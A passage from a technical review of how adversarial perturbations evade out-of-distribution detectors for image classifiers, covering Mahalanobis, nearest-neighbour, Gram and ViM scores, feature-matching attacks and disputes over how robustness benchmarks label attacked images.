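and the detector uses the smallest of these distances. If the features are uncorrelated, MDₖ is the sum of the squared gaps between z and μₖ, each divided by the variance of that feature. Chen and colleagues attacked a version that combines several layers, while Fort used only the features just before the class scores.

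The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a second distance, MD₀, to one Gaussian fitted to all the training images without regard to their labels:

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

It is low for an image that lies much closer to one class than to the training set in general.

The k-nearest-neighbour score needs no averages and no covariance. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, which gives u = z/‖z‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training vector u₍ₖ₎:

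rₖ(z) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The rescaling means that an attacker has to match only the direction of a familiar feature vector, not its length.

The Gram-matrix score reads many layers. At each layer, it measures how strongly pairs of channels (the separate pattern maps that a convolutional layer computes) are active at the same places in the image. If aᵢ(s) is the activation of channel i at position s, the entry of order p is

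gᵢⱼ = (Σₛ aᵢ(s)ᵖ aⱼ(s)ᵖ)^(1/p)

For each class, the detector stores the smallest and largest value of each entry over the training images. If an entry g of a new image falls inside the stored range for the image's predicted class, it adds nothing to the score. An entry below the range adds (min − g)/|min|, and one above it adds (g − max)/|max|. For example, if two channels have activations (1, 2) and (0, 1) at two positions, their first-order entry is 1·0 + 2·1 = 2. With a stored range of 3 to 5, this entry adds (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3. The detector divides each layer's total by the typical total on held-out familiar images and adds up the results.

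ViM combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and takes the length of whatever part of z lies outside them, the residual. A constant α scales the residual to the size of a typical top logit. Up to a transformation that preserves the ranking, the score is

α‖residual‖ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where z₁ to z_K are the logits, so it equals the energy plus a penalty for unusual features. The energy score could not separate images with features (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) when the logits were the first two features. If the training features vary only in the first two, the residuals are 0 and 50. With α = 0.1, the ViM scores are −3.13 and 1.87, which is easy to tell apart.

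### If the features match, the scores match

Except for the Gram score and the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis, these detectors compute their scores from the features of a single layer. ViM also uses logits, but the last layer computes those from the same features. Any such score has the form s(f(x)), where f maps an image to its features. If a small perturbation δ gives an outlier x exactly the same features as a familiar image x′, so that f(x + δ) = f(x′), then both images get the same score, and a detector that accepts x′ must also accept x + δ. This holds for any function s, so it also applies to future scores of this form.

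The outlier can usually evade the detector if its features nearly match those of the familiar image. If the rescaled features of the two images are a distance d apart, their nearest-neighbour scores differ by at most d. For the Mahalanobis score, the effect of any remaining difference depends on its direction, because the formula divides by the variance in each direction.

Whether small perturbations can produce such matches is an empirical question, and it was first answered before most of these scores existed. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and a guide image of another class. They looked for an image within a fixed distance of the source whose features came as close as possible to the guide's:

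minimize ‖f(x) − f(x_guide)‖² subject to ‖x − x_source‖∞ < ε

Their usual budget was 10 brightness levels, slightly more than the 8 used in later detector studies. With that budget, the optimization removed on average 88% of the distance between source and guide in the 4,096-feature layer before the class scores of CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. With 5 levels, it removed 68%. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network gave the perturbed image the guide's class 95% of the time and never the source's.

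Sabour and colleagues also took measurements relevant to detectors that use neighbours or local density. On CaffeNet, 71% of the perturbed images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, and 95% shared at least two. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%. The perturbed images also fitted a Gaussian model of the guide's neighbourhood about as well as real images from that neighbourhood did. A detector that used only this layer would have had little basis for rejecting them.

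These experiments started from natural photographs, mostly from ImageNet itself, and did not test a detector. In one respect their task was harder than an attacker's, because the guide images were random. An attacker can choose whichever familiar image is easiest to reach, and only needs to move the features far enough to cross the detector's threshold.

The method also sometimes failed on small images, which matters for detectors tested on them. On handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, it worked in some cases, but in others Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger perturbations, until traces of the guide became visible. On a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the optimization often stopped well short of the guide's features, although it succeeded on the class scores. The argument's premise is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a particular network.

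Sabour and colleagues also ran the attack on untrained networks with random weights. With one kind of random weights, the attack closed the same 88% of the distance in the last feature layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks work by adding real but faint evidence of a class, since an untrained network has not learned to detect such evidence. They suggest that the structure of deep networks may be part of the cause.

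### Aiming at the detector's own reference points

The first distance-based detector to face an attack of this kind was OpenMax. It compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class, and estimates from the distances how likely the image is to belong to none of them. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked it on an ImageNet network by following the gradient of

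½‖t − f(x)‖²

where t is a target they could choose freely. They started from eight photographs, two patterned images that people cannot recognise, and two images of random noise. With each one they tried to reach every other class, 999 or 1,000 in all, within 500 steps.

The attack's success against OpenMax depended on its target. One target was an extreme set of logits, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others, which gives softmax complete confidence but is far from the logits of any real image. With this target, the attack succeeded for between 64.5% and 91.0% of the classes, depending on the starting image. When the target was the class average that OpenMax itself uses, the success rate rose to between 94.7% and 100%. By this measure OpenMax was as easy to fool as softmax. Testing only the first target would have suggested that measuring distance gives useful protection.

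The noise images, which OpenMax labelled unknown before the attack, reached about 95% of the classes. Their changes were no more visible than those to the photographs, with perceived similarity averaging 0.999 for the noise and between 0.991 and 0.997 for the photographs. This comparison favours the noise, because the similarity measure depends on local structure and hardly registers a faint change in an image already full of contrast. The experiment also used only twelve starting images. Rozsa and colleagues set no cap on the change per pixel, so the results do not show what per-pixel limit the attack could succeed within.

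### Dividing by the variance

Mahalanobis distance detects outliers well because it gives the most weight to features that hardly vary within a class. An outlier often has an ordinary value on a feature that varies a lot and a slightly wrong value on one that barely varies. Dividing by the variance makes the slightly wrong value count for much more.

Take a class whose average is at (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.01 for its two features. An outlier at (1, 0.5) has a squared distance of

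1²/4 + 0.5²/0.01 = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25

If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of familiar images have a squared distance below 5.99, so the detector rejects the outlier, whose squared distance is 25.25. Moving the second feature by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, cuts the squared distance to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the detector accepts it. Moving the first feature by the same amount, from 1 to 0.6, would cut the squared distance only to 25.09.

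An attacker can use the gradient to find which feature to move. At (1, 0.5), the slope of the squared distance is 0.5 for the first feature and 100 for the second. The attack also works in reverse. A familiar image at (1, 0.1) has a squared distance of 1.25, and raising its second feature by 0.4 increases the squared distance to 25.25.

Making a familiar image look like an outlier may well be easier in high dimensions than making an outlier look familiar. A familiar image becomes suspicious if it moves far enough along any one direction in which familiar features vary little, while an outlier has to lose its excess in every direction where it stands out. This would explain why Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that, at 8/255, perturbing the familiar images hurt the Mahalanobis detector far more than perturbing the outliers, although they did not test the explanation.

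Mahalanobis distance is vulnerable when a feature varies little across natural photographs but responds strongly to patterns that an attacker can add. The covariance matrix reflects only the low variation, because it is calculated from unperturbed images. Low variance alone does not help an attacker. If every value of a feature shrinks by a factor of 20, its standard deviation and its slope with respect to the pixels shrink by the same factor, so the distance and the attacker's influence on it stay the same.

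The relative score removes part of the weakness. Suppose there are two equally common classes, centred at 0 and 8 on the first feature and both at 0 on the second, with the same variances as before. Over the whole training set, the first feature has an average of 4 and a variance of 20, while the second still has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.01. For the outlier at (1, 0.5):

MD = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25

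MD₀ = (1 − 4)²/20 + 25 = 25.45

RMD = −0.20

After the move to (1, 0.1), MD is 1.25, MD₀ is 1.45 and RMD is still −0.20. The second feature has the same spread within each class as in the whole training set, so it cancels out of RMD, and neither the attacker nor the detector can use it. Even before the attack, the outlier's RMD of −0.20 is within the range of familiar images, since a familiar image at (2, 0.1) has an RMD of 0.80.

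### Three scores on one transformer

Fort measured how much the choice of score matters when everything else stays fixed. He used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. He perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 images to look familiar and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged.

One photograph of an airplane had a Mahalanobis distance of about 2,800, typical of CIFAR-10 images on this network. The attack reduced it to about 600, while in-distribution CIFAR-100 images cluster around 1,000. The airplane's features ended up closer to a class average than those of most real images of that class. A detector could reject images that are unusually close, but the attacker could then stop at 1,000.

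The table gives the AUROC before the attack and under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255. The last column converts the drop in AUROC into a distance between the two groups of scores, using the bell-curve formula from the section on how far detection falls. This distance roughly measures how far the attack moved the outliers, allowing for the scores' different starting points.

| Outliers, size of the attacked image | Score | Untouched | At 1/255 | Shift |
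|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 384 × 384 | MSP | 0.943 | 0.275 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 384 × 384 | Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 384 × 384 | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 224 × 224 | Mahalanobis | 0.977 | 0.561 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 224 × 224 | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.969 | 0.698 | 1.35 |
| SVHN, 384 × 384 | Mahalanobis | 0.994 | 0.345 | 2.91 |
| SVHN, 384 × 384 | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.972 | 0.432 | 2.08 |
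| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.931 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.901 | 0.61 |

In the first three rows, plain Mahalanobis keeps a higher AUROC than MSP because it started higher. The attack moved both scores by about the same amount. The relative score moved much less than the other two, and a 30-point gap is too large to be sampling error with 128 images.

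The size of the attacked image matters a great deal. The software enlarges the 32 × 32 CIFAR images to 384 × 384 before the transformer processes them. In most of his tests, Fort attacked the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values to change. When he perturbed the small image and enlarged it afterwards, Mahalanobis lost only five points. So one brightness level does little damage when the attacker can supply only a CIFAR-sized file, at least with this attack. The extra pixels give the attacker more room because the transformer does not start by averaging each block of nearly identical pixels. But attacking the enlarged image increased the shift for Mahalanobis only about fourfold, well below the factor of 12 that a square-root rule would give.

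The relative score also loses its lead at 32 × 32, where it is three points behind. This comparison appears to have used only 32 perturbed images, so the order of the two scores could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the relative score has a large advantage.

### Is the relative score's lead real?

Part of the lead may come from how the attack was run. Fort used no projection and recorded each score when the first pixel value had moved by 1/255. By then, a pixel whose gradient had changed sign along the way may hardly have moved, so the attack uses less of its budget when signs change more often.

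The relative score probably causes more such changes of sign. If J is the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to the pixels, its gradient is

2Jᵀ[Σ⁻¹(z − μₖ) − Σ₀⁻¹(z − μ₀)]

where μ₀ and Σ₀ describe the whole training set. This is the difference between two vectors that partly cancel, so a modest change in either one can reverse the sign of the result. With projection, the lagging pixels would have time to catch up.

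At 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues did use projection, but with only ten steps. Both scores fell below an AUROC of 0.5 in every test on their ordinarily trained transformers. The relative score still had the higher AUROC in three of the four one-sided tests on these networks, and the same bell-curve conversion gives it the smaller shift in all four.

The relative score therefore seems harder to attack, as the cancelling feature in the example suggests it should be. How much harder is uncertain, and the advantage is too small to matter once the budget reaches a few brightness levels. A longer projected attack on both scores at 1/255 would show how much of the 30-point gap remains.

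### Do scores that read many layers fare better?

The matching argument is weaker for a detector that uses features from many layers. An early layer keeps most of the detail in the picture, so a house number's features there can match a truck's only if the pixels nearly match too. On CaffeNet, Sabour and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 10 levels and closed 88% of the distance in the last feature layer, but only 34% in the second convolutional layer. With a limit of 25 levels, they closed 55% in that earlier layer.

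A detector tests whether an image looks typical, not whether it matches one particular familiar image, so an attacker can imitate different familiar images at different layers. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) based an attack on this idea in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. The attack perturbs a batch of 250 images together so that their features have the same distribution as those of a set of natural guide images.

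Their measure of the difference between two sets of images A and B is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). At layer i, it uses the similarity

kᵢ(a, b) = exp(−‖fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b)‖² / 2σᵢ²)

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between them. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The attack minimizes

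γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(guides, perturbed images) + classification loss

with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. The classification loss pushes each image towards a class that the attacker has picked, and γ sets the balance between reaching that class and looking typical.

Kaya and colleagues first tried it on one layer at a time of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, just under eight brightness levels. To check whether the resulting features looked natural, they applied a statistical test to batches of 100 perturbed images and 100 natural ones. The test wrongly flags natural batches about 5% of the time. After an attack on the 5th layer, it flagged 3% of the batches at that layer but 100% at the 14th. Matching the features at one layer had made those at another look abnormal, which would help a defender who combines layers.

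When the attack included all the layers, the test flagged at most 3% of the batches at any layer, and 97% of the images still reached the attacker's chosen class. Raising γ from 32 to 128 made the images even harder to detect, but only 58% of them reached the chosen class. An attacker who wants an outlier to pass as any familiar class could drop the classification loss and avoid this trade-off.

Matching a single guide image does not work at every layer because no one guide is a near neighbour throughout the network. Kaya and colleagues measured whether images that were close at one layer were also close at another, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the 2nd and 5th layers but 0.16 between the 2nd and 14th. When they matched individual guides, as Sabour and colleagues had, the test flagged more than 60% of the batches at the majority of layers.

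They then used the attack against ReAct, an OOD detector that clips large activations before computing the energy score. The outliers came from SVHN, and the budget was smaller, at 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. On unperturbed outliers, ReAct had an FPR95 of 19%, compared with 24% for plain energy. On perturbed ones, its FPR95 was 95%, the same as random guessing. The MMD part of the objective contains neither ReAct's clipping rule nor the energy formula, so matching the features was enough to defeat the score, as expected from the general argument.

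In another experiment, the outliers were photographs of the Boeing 747 and the familiar images were photographs of the 737. A test on the features of an ImageNet network always distinguished the two in batches of 100 before the attack, but never did afterward, even in batches of 300.

These results depend on the attacker's access to the network. When Kaya and colleagues computed perturbations on one ResNet-50 and applied them to another with the same design, 46% of the images changed class, and the most sensitive layer flagged 84% of the batches of 100. A defender with enough attacked images can also find traces of the attack. With 2,000 of them, half for tuning and half for testing, the best detector flagged 78% of the batches from the all-layer attack. An ordinary OOD detector judges one image at a time, so it cannot use this method.

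### Nearest-neighbour and Gram scores

The evidence is thinner for the two scores that keep the most information about the training set. Among the studies in this section, only Kaya and colleagues tested a detector based on nearest neighbours, JTLA, which collects neighbour statistics from every layer. They tested it on in-distribution images whose predicted class had been changed, not on outliers. JTLA's FPR95 rose from 83% under an ordinary classifier attack to 90% under the all-layer attack, but it was already close to chance and had little room to get worse. A detector that estimates the density of the last features, a close relative of the nearest-neighbour score, had its FPR95 rise from 40% to 95%.

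The matching argument applies in full to the standard nearest-neighbour score, because the score uses a single layer. The score also has a usable gradient, so an attacker can find the k-th closest training vector, take a step towards it, and search again. If k is 50, the outlier has to reach a region where at least 50 training images lie close together, but most regions around a class meet this condition. The overlap in neighbours that Sabour and colleagues found suggests that this is feasible on large photographs, but their failures on small ones leave more doubt for CIFAR.

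The Gram score is harder to attack because it compares pairs of channels in many layers, which gives the attacker far more numbers to control. But each number only has to fall inside a stored range, and a single unusual training image can permanently widen that range. Once a number is inside its range, it adds nothing to the score and the attacker can ignore it.

The Gram score could also appear robust only because its gradient is numerically unstable. At order 10, two activations of 0.01 give a product of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic, while the slope of the tenth root grows without limit as its argument approaches zero. A simple attack may therefore fail because its gradients are zero, enormous or undefined. None of the studies here attacked the Gram score directly. A high AUROC under such an attack could count as robustness only if the attack replaced the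 unstable high orders with something smoother or matched the channel activations themselves.

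## Why do some detectors look robust in published tests?

Many published tests attack the classifier and then check whether the detector rejects the attacked images. A detector can do almost perfectly in such a test and still fail when an attacker targets its score directly. In one test of 16 post-hoc detectors, Mahalanobis ranked first with a nearly perfect AUROC on an ImageNet network, although earlier studies had already pushed the same kind of score below chance by attacking it directly.

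### Same images, opposite grades

A tester first has to choose whether to attack the detector's score directly or to attack the classifier and change the score only as a side effect.

The tester also has to decide how the detector should treat an image that fools the classifier, and studies disagree. Lorenz and colleagues count these images as outliers, so a detector does well if it scores them as less familiar than untouched images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues count them as in-distribution, so a detector does well if it still scores them as more familiar than real outliers.

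| Test | What the attack changes | Images perturbed | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues' benchmark | Predicted class | Familiar | Reject |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues' classifier attack | Predicted class | Familiar | Accept |
| Inlier attack | Detector score | Familiar | Accept |
| Outlier attack | Detector score | Outliers | Reject |

Suppose that untouched photographs all have an MSP of 0.9, outliers have 0.6, and a classifier attack gives the photographs a wrong class and an MSP of 0.99. With these same images and scores, MSP gets an AUROC of 0 under Lorenz and colleagues' rule, because every attacked photograph looks more familiar than every untouched one. It gets an AUROC of 1 under Azizmalayeri and colleagues' rule, because every attacked photograph looks more familiar than every outlier.

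The first two tests in the table don't perturb the outliers, so their results don't show whether a perturbed mailbox would get past the detector.

### Sixteen detectors, four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues presented their benchmark at a workshop of ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They added attacked images to the OpenOOD framework and ran 16 post-hoc detectors on already trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class version of ImageNet. They used four classifier attacks:

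- PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR images and 4/255 on the ImageNet images.
- FGSM, a single step with the same budgets.
- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change, measured as Euclidean distance, that gives the image a different class.
- Masked PGD, which alters only a randomly placed square of 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR or 60 × 60 on ImageNet. It has no limit on the size of the change, so people can see it.

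PGD changed the predicted class of 99.88% of images on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. DeepFool succeeded on every image on both models. FGSM succeeded on 59% and 93% of images, respectively, and masked PGD on 68% and 98%.

The table gives the AUROC of nine of the detectors, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet-1K second. A value near 1 means the detector scored the attacked images as less familiar than the untouched ones.

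| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.436 / 0.041 | 0.811 / 0.705 | 0.869 / 0.608 | 0.747 / 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.396 / 0.001 | 0.810 / 0.744 | 0.847 / 0.638 | 0.738 / 0.106 |
| ODIN | 0.333 / 0.009 | 0.832 / 0.726 | 0.840 / 0.655 | 0.741 / 0.159 |
| ReAct | 0.452 / 0.042 | 0.798 / 0.741 | 0.842 / 0.629 | 0.732 / 0.201 |
| Gram | 0.225 / 0.001 | 0.565 / 0.597 | 0.609 / 0.550 | 0.556 / 0.044 |
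| ViM | 0.568 / 0.052 | 0.844 / 0.713 | 0.849 / 0.599 | 0.744 / 0.245 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.692 / 0.557 | 0.821 / 0.684 | 0.858 / 0.581 | 0.750 / 0.484 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 / 0.952 | 0.807 / 0.733 | 0.858 / 0.651 | 0.758 / 0.510 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 / 0.9995 | 0.792 / 0.529 | 0.796 / 0.492 | 0.699 / 0.900 |

Lorenz and colleagues report AUROC as a percentage, so their table lists the energy score's 0.001 under PGD as 0.12 and Mahalanobis's 0.9995 as 99.95. They concluded that all 16 detectors performed inadequately and that only the two Mahalanobis scores had any real ability to detect attacks on the ImageNet network.

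Detector rankings depend heavily on the attack used. Under PGD on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis was the best of the 16 detectors and energy was among the worst. Under FGSM, energy was the best, at 0.744, and Mahalanobis was the worst, at 0.529. Papers that tested only PGD could therefore recommend different detectors from papers that tested only FGSM, even for the same network.

In at least one version of the published table, the AUROC column for Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, repeats the column for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200. In the ImageNet-200 column, each detector also has the same figure for FGSM as for DeepFool. Different networks, datasets and attacks would not produce matching figures throughout, so anyone citing these columns should check the latest version first. The CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 columns show no such repetition.

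### Why PGD flatters Mahalanobis

Lorenz and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute the robustness of Mahalanobis distance to its use of the features' covariance. This can't fully explain it, because the detector uses the same covariance under FGSM and does barely better than chance. A more likely reason is that PGD on the classifier's loss overshoots.

The loss that a classifier attack maximizes, −log p_y, keeps growing after the predicted class has changed, because the correct class y can still become less likely. Its slope is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong. An attack with many steps and a large perturbation budget therefore continues to raise the wrong class's logit, often well above the logits of ordinary photographs. The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the features, so an extreme logit requires extreme features.

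A network with one feature h and two classes shows the effect. In each class, h is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is −1 in the first class and +1 in the second. The logits are −h and h, which are correct if the classes are equally common. An image of the first class starts at h = −1.

| Position of the image | h | Predicted class | MSP | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
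|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −1 | Correct | 0.881 | −1.13 | 0 |
| Just past the boundary | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.731 | −0.81 | 0.25 |
| After a long attack | 9 | Wrong | 1.000 | −9.00 | 64 |
| At the wrong class's average | 1 | Wrong | 0.881 | −1.13 | 0 |

At h = 9, MSP and energy score the image as more familiar than any typical photograph, while its Mahalanobis distance is enormous. PGD produced the same pattern on the ResNet-50. At h = 0.5, the class is already wrong but the features are normal for either class, so the Mahalanobis distance provides little evidence of the attack, and the lower confidence gives MSP and energy a small advantage. FGSM and DeepFool probably leave many images in this state, because FGSM stops after one step and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.

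Other entries in Lorenz and colleagues' table fit this account:

- The nearest-neighbour score rescales every feature vector to the same length, so it ignores the part of the overshoot that only makes the vector longer. On the ResNet-50 under PGD it had an AUROC of 0.557.
- The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the whole training set, which also grows when the features overshoot. In the example, the training set as a whole has a variance of 2, so at h = 9 the relative score is 64 − 40.5 = 23.5. The attack is still obvious but less extreme, and the measured AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.9995.
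- ViM adds a penalty only for the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. An overshoot along those directions lowers the energy term without raising the penalty, and ViM had an AUROC of 0.052.

The Gram score is harder to explain. It penalises activations outside the range recorded in training, so an overshoot should raise it. Instead, PGD lowered it, making the images look more familiar, and Lorenz and colleagues do not discuss why. No study here tested the overshoot explanation directly. A direct test would record the features after each step of the attack and check whether Mahalanobis begins to reject the images only after the class has changed.

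An attacker who knows about the detector would stop at h = 1, as in the last row of the example, where the image is misclassified but all three scores are the same as at the start. Gursoy and Mansard's combined attack on the classifier and detector searches for such points.

An energy detector could catch the PGD images too, by rejecting any image with unusually low energy. On the ResNet-50, reversing the energy score changes its AUROC from 0.0012 to 0.9988, almost as good as Mahalanobis. But this rule would also be useless against an attacker who stops before the energy gets that low, and it rejects the ordinary photographs that are easiest for the classifier.

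Direct attacks on Mahalanobis scores avoid the overshoot because they optimize the distance itself. Chen and colleagues and Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed both familiar and unfamiliar images and drove the AUROC of such scores on CIFAR-10 well below 0.5. These studies used different networks from Lorenz and colleagues and counted perturbed familiar images as in-distribution, so their figures aren't directly comparable with 0.9995. They still show that the covariance matrix doesn't protect the score when the attacker optimizes against that score.

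### Swapping the target of the attack

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on each of two detectors, neither of them post-hoc. The first, Open-Set Adversarial Defense (OSAD), trains a classifier on perturbed familiar images and adds denoising layers, an auto-encoder that reconstructs the clean image, and a self-supervised task. Its developers had tested its detection only with attacks on the classifier. The second, the team's own Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), is a small network trained to separate the features of familiar images from those of real and generated outliers.

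Both tests used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. The detection figures under an attack on the detector match those Azizmalayeri and colleagues report when only the in-distribution images are perturbed, at 8/255, so the outliers were apparently not perturbed.

| Measure | OSAD, classifier attack | OSAD, detector attack | ATD, classifier attack | ATD, detector attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.419 | 0.777 | 0.622 | 0.847 |
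| Detection AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 | 0.918 | 0.837 |

Under a classifier attack, OSAD misclassified most images but still had a fairly good AUROC of 0.813. Under a detector attack, it classified more than three quarters of the images correctly but could barely tell them from outliers. Its original tests had therefore measured how much attacks on the classifier also disturbed the detector.

This comparison also did not use the strongest available attack on the detectors. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed both the outliers and the familiar images, OSAD's AUROC fell to 0.251. ATD's was still 0.693, even though they used 100 attack steps against ATD and ten against OSAD.

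Chen and colleagues' threshold test at 1/255 had similar results. On CIFAR-10, the nine detectors, including some trained on perturbed images, rejected between 4.0% and 13.0% of images attacked to fool the classifier, compared with 5% of untouched images. On CIFAR-100, the share was between 0.06% and 8.1%. The small budget gave the attack less room to overshoot than in Lorenz and colleagues' test.

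These small shares matter because the attack succeeded against the classifier. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network classified 7.3% of the attacked images correctly and MSP rejected 0.06% of them, so at least 92.6% were both misclassified and accepted. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 63.9%.

### Is a perturbed stop sign still a stop sign?

Chen and colleagues do not consider these low rejection rates a fault, because a perturbed stop sign is still in-distribution by their definition. They also take the low rates as evidence that classifier-attacked images are closer to in-distribution inputs than to out-of-distribution ones.

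The definition is consistent, but the evidence adds little to it. That evidence relies on the detectors' outputs to determine which output is correct, and the outputs depend on the attack. By the same reasoning, the Mahalanobis detector's result of 0.9995 on Lorenz and colleagues' ResNet-50 would prove that attacked images are outliers.

Some researchers count attacked images as outliers because the classifier will mislabel them, so the system would do better to reject them. Gursoy and Mansard take this view in testing TriScore, and Lorenz and colleagues grade their detectors in the same way. Yet Lorenz and colleagues also state that an attack doesn't change which distribution an image belongs to, and they describe attacked images as perturbed versions of in-distribution data rather than data from a completely different distribution. Their benchmark therefore rewards detectors for rejecting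 images that they themselves define as in-distribution.

Lorenz and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. They compared the heat maps of each image before and after an attack, using the pixel-by-pixel difference and a measure of structural similarity. Many attacked images had clearly different maps, which suggests that the attack moves the network's attention to other parts of the picture. The photograph still shows the same object, so the change is in the network's response. A changed map is also not a reliable sign of an error, because DeepFool changed the class of every image but left many of the maps almost unchanged.

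Karunanayake and colleagues classify adversarial examples as a covariate shift, a change in an image's appearance that does not introduce a new class, and place them closer to the training data than changes of style or domain. They use "robust OOD detection" for detectors that correctly classify inputs perturbed to fool the detector, and "unified robustness" for methods that handle both classifier attacks and ordinary outliers.

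Their formula for robust OOD detection shows why one detector can't satisfy everybody. Let g(x) = 1 mean that the detector accepts x, and let f(x) be the predicted class. For a familiar image x and a budget ε, robust OOD detection requires

g(x + δ) = 1 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A detector that is supposed to catch successful classifier attacks has to satisfy

g(x + δ) = 0 whenever f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

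If any allowed δ changes the predicted class, the detector would have to both accept and reject x + δ. The two requirements are compatible only if no allowed δ changes the predicted class of a familiar image, and then there are no successful classifier attacks to catch. Karunanayake and colleagues' formula for unified robustness avoids the conflict by requiring the classifier to keep its prediction under perturbation and the detector to be right only on untouched inputs. They also mention methods that detect both outliers and classifier attacks with the same technique but different weights and thresholds. In practice, these are two detectors, and each can have its own correct answers.

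For the car, rejecting the perturbed stop sign is better only if the classifier has misread it. Neither labelling rule depends on whether it has, since the first always counts acceptance as correct and the second counts rejection as correct. A more informative test would report separately how many attacked images the system misclassified and accepted, and how many it classified correctly but rejected.

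### What a claim of robustness has to pass

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels for evaluating a detector:

1. Test it on strong attacks, with settings that do not weaken them. They advise against FGSM because it takes only one step.
2. Go beyond a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They recommend ImageNet-1K, whose image size and objects are closer to real uses.
3. Work out a strategy for countering the attack, and take into account how an attacker could get around it.
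4. Test it against adaptive attacks, or against outliers perturbed so that the detector accepts them.

At the third level, defences only seem to work because they hide the gradient. Suppose a detector rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it computes its score. A tiny change in a value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the score but leave it out when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and Lorenz and colleagues cite it as an easy way to fool detectors.

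Researchers can check for hidden gradients by computing perturbations on other networks and applying them to the detector. These should do less damage than a direct attack, and if they do more, the direct attack is probably broken. ATD passed this check. Under perturbations transferred from seven other detectors, with both groups perturbed, its AUROC was between 0.865 and 0.928, compared with 0.693 under a direct attack.

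Lorenz and colleagues want any new detector to go through at least the first of their four levels, even if it isn't meant to be robust, so that users can see its limits. They do not require all four for every detector. They included the fourth for completeness from a security research standpoint and do not consider it the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

That is reasonable for a detector meant only for natural outliers, but a claim that a detector withstands small perturbations needs the fourth level. Mahalanobis on the ResNet-50 detected a strong attack on ImageNet-1K almost perfectly, as the first two levels require, but this shows only that it flags images altered by standard PGD on that classifier. Lorenz and colleagues' benchmark doesn't go further, since none of its attacks used a detector's score.

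An evaluation at the fourth level should perturb both outliers and familiar images, because the wording of that level allows a tester to perturb only the outliers. ATOM, which trains a classifier on difficult outliers and is designed to withstand perturbed ones, did much worse when the familiar images were perturbed instead. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' 100-step test at 8/255, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, its AUROC was 0.925 without an attack, 0.728 with perturbed outliers and 0.089 with perturbed familiar images.

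## Does an adversarially trained classifier make the scores robust?

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images, helps post-hoc detectors a good deal against changes of one brightness level. At eight levels it leaves them near chance, and it makes them worse on untouched images. It helps because a small perturbation can change a post-hoc score only by changing the classifier's logits or internal values, and adversarial training is the most effective known way to keep a classifier's outputs nearly unchanged. The detector is still post-hoc if the training uses no outliers, because an engineer can compute MSP or a Mahalanobis distance from the finished network.

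### What the training objective constrains

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss −log F_y(x) on each training image x with label y. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log F_y(x + δ)

Adversarial training cannot find the exact perturbation that maximizes the loss on each image, so it approximates it with a short PGD attack on the classifier, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Chen and colleagues used two attack steps per image for a budget of 1/255.

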